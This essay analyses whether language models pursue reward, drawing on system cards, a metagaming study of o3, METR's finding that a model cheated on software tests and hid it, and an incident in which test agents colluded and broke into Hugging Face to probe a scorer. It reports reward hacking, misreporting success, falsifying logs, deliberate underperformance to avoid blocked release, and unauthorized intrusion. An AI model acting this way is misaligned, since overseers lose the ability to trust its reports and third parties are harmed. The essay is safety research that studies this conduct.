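Suppose a novelist says that she will click thumbs-up only if the model harshly criticizes her book, and that reading the review will upset her for days. A model that values the click would write a harsh review. A model that values pleasing her would look for something kinder to say, and a model that has learned a flattering style would call the book a masterpiece. OpenAI described no test of this kind. The new instructions don't help us choose between the explanations, because any of these models could flatter less when told to.

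I think a learned style is the simplest explanation. The model could have got high rewards by agreeing with whatever people expressed, without considering clicks or people's happiness. It also fuelled people's anger, which is weak evidence against a goal of making them happy, since a model with that goal would presumably have tried to calm them down.

### Graders that nobody mentioned

Newer models usually reason in writing before they act, and their developers can read this reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes examples from early in the model's reinforcement learning in which it wrote about a "grader" in tasks that never mentioned one. The model was apparently responding to cues such as unusually detailed instructions and a bare computer with a single working application.

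In one task, the model had to write a post in a business's scheduling tool and wasn't sure whether to add the business's signature. It decided by listing what the grader would probably check. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be wrong and considered how to satisfy the grader, instead of asking what the user meant.

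Anthropic worried that the model seemed at this stage to put looking successful above being successful. Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning about graders in the finished model, which also misled people about its success less often than earlier models did. But in one of 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, a version of the model couldn't fully reconcile two requirements and favoured the one it thought a grader could check.

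A model may also think about a grader without writing about it. Anthropic looked for this with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, picked 50 random points in each, and had another Claude model judge whether each description concerned a grader. In about 5% of the episodes, there were signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own writing mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

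Anthropic doesn't trust this method to give precise rates, and a rough calculation shows how much small errors matter. Suppose that one positive judgement is enough to flag an episode, and that the judge makes a false positive once in every thousand descriptions. With 50 descriptions per episode, errors alone would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of the episodes. The method can also miss real cases. If a model thinks about a grader at 1% of the points in an episode, a random sample of 50 points misses this about 60% of the time. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the tool isn't inventing these thoughts, and it believes the true rate could be above 5%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a broader objection, that the evaluators behind the card come largely from the same family of models and may share its assumptions.

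In 200 scenarios, Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with a related belief, "this is a test". The model then deceived people more often and helped more with misuse, so believing that it is being tested may make it behave somewhat better. However, suppressing unrelated activity had smaller effects in the same direction, and suppressing the test-related activity also made the model's output worse in general.

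Højmark and colleagues mention a similar finding from the card for Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. The model increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and this can affect what it does. They count both cards as evidence that models are aware of graders, which is different from measuring reward-seeking.

### How reasoning about oversight grows

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to describe a model's reasoning about feedback or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario it is given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The study, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, follows o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training.

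Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on tests of this kind. It never wrote this in tests of ability, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight, called metagaming, became more common there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

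The increase also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a quiz, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, and in another, that scoring below it would. Thoughts about evaluation became much more common only in the first version. In the second, the model faced no trade-off in answering as well as it could. If these thoughts were only a verbal habit, I would expect them to have increased in both versions.

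The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there, whereas the coding models rarely looked for their reward in the maze. But reasoning more about reward didn't always change its behavior. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it considered more and more ideas about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started.

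The results after OpenAI had given o3 its remaining training, including safety training, were mixed:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Quiz where a good score prevents release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

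The apparent success in the logs test may only mean that the model learned to stop writing about oversight while still thinking about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether it did. The improvement might also be temporary. A reader commenting on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that reasoning about reward increased again when researchers gave more ability training to models that had already had safety training.

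The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, writing about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may just write about them less.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In OpenAI's samples, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns.

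### Reflexes or flexible pursuit

Some models cheat graders as well as thinking about them. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR wanted to estimate the longest task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

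A model could cheat this much because it flexibly pursues a score, or because it has learned many separate tricks. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* favours the second explanation for most of the problems people have with models in everyday work. Its example is that models often overstate how well their work went. A user can easily convince Claude Opus that she dislikes this, but can hardly get it to stop. If the model were trying to satisfy her, or even to fool her, knowing that she dislikes it should change its behaviour.

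This resembles the devaluation test on rats, in which an animal that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants is acting out of habit. The comparison is imperfect because the user has devalued only her own approval, so a model that expects some other grader to like confident claims would also keep making them.

One of the metagaming study's researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the contrastive experiments. The essay's writer already accepted this, so the two mainly disagreed about how much it explains outside tests. Another participant in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggested that both kinds of behaviour depend on the grader. On this view, a model that can guess exactly what a simple grader checks puts all its effort into that, but when the grading is complex and the task realistic, the easiest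 way to score well is to do what the user wants. If so, a smile agent would be most single-minded about the button when it could tell exactly what makes the person press it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part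 in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents were already confident that their exercise was impossible, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents had also worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of making contact, but they thought these wouldn't be enough because the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They had spent days before the attack on joint projects to get round this check, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would reveal more about it.

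OpenAI had never put the check in place, and according to METR the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. The agents were therefore acting on a false assumption about how they would be scored. We would expect this of agents that pursue a grade, and it is much harder to explain as a set of habits that each happened to earn reward in the past.

Individual agents also had other motives. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to learn something for the group. An agent that had already seen its answer by a forbidden route often believed it had no score left to lose, and other agents used this belief to persuade it to volunteer. The belief explains why such an agent would see little risk in volunteering, but not why it would help. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research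 would be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that wanted only its own grade would have had less reason to help.

Trying to tamper with a scorer is attempted wireheading by the definition used here. But these agents were given an impossible exercise, so the incident doesn't show that they would choose getting the grade over doing a task they could do.

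METR's reading of the motive depends heavily on what the agents wrote. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to impress the scorer. But most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and was one of the two models involved in the attack. Some of the data was missing, and OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained the research model. METR couldn't run that model, so it couldn't change an agent's beliefs about the scorer and see whether the agent still attacked. It also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

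### What a sentence about reward can mean

Suppose the smile agent writes "a pun will get me more reward" and then tells a pun. Turner lists four things that sentence could reflect.

When an agent writes that it wants reward, it may only be wording something loosely or imitating text about AI. Neither explanation involves wanting reward, and a sentence that is only imitation might have little to do with what the agent chooses. Otherwise, the agent may want reward as a means to something else or for its own sake.

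| Why the agent writes about reward | If it learns that its grade will have no further effect | If the grader wants a joke that the audience will hate |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording for doing well | Still tries to tell a good joke | Probably sides with the audience |
| Imitation of text about AI | Depends on what really drives it | Depends on what really drives it |
| Reward as a means | Stops caring about the grade | Sides with the grader as long as the grade matters |
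| Reward as an end | Still tries to get a high grade | Sides with the grader |

The metagaming study supports more than one of these readings. The o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, which suggests loose wording. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, in connection with deception, evaluation and alignment in general, as if it had picked up the vocabulary of AI safety research. But as training went on, words such as "reward" and "scoreboard" referred more often to something outside the scenario. Together with the search for a grader, this makes it unlikely that all the talk of reward was meaningless.

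A model may also choose an action before finding a reason for it. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one participant describes a model that wants to do something its capability training favoured, then finds a way to interpret the developers as wanting it too. Anyone who read only that interpretation would conclude that the model was trying to be obedient. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the model's written reasoning.

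All four readings can produce the same sentence followed by the same pun, so more transcripts can't replace an intervention like the contrastive experiments.

Observation reveals even less about goals that extend over years. If reviewers check 10,000 conversations and find no sign of a long-run plan, they can be 95% confident that such signs appear in fewer than about 0.03% of similar conversations. But an agent waiting for a rare opportunity would behave well in all the conversations they checked.

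The best hint that a model may be concerned with what happens after its task comes from the quiz that o3 could fail on purpose. The released model sometimes did so, and OpenAI's researchers think this was at least partly because a good score would have blocked its release or restricted its abilities, consequences that would come after the quiz. The result doesn't show how far ahead the model was looking, or whether being released would have served any goal it had.
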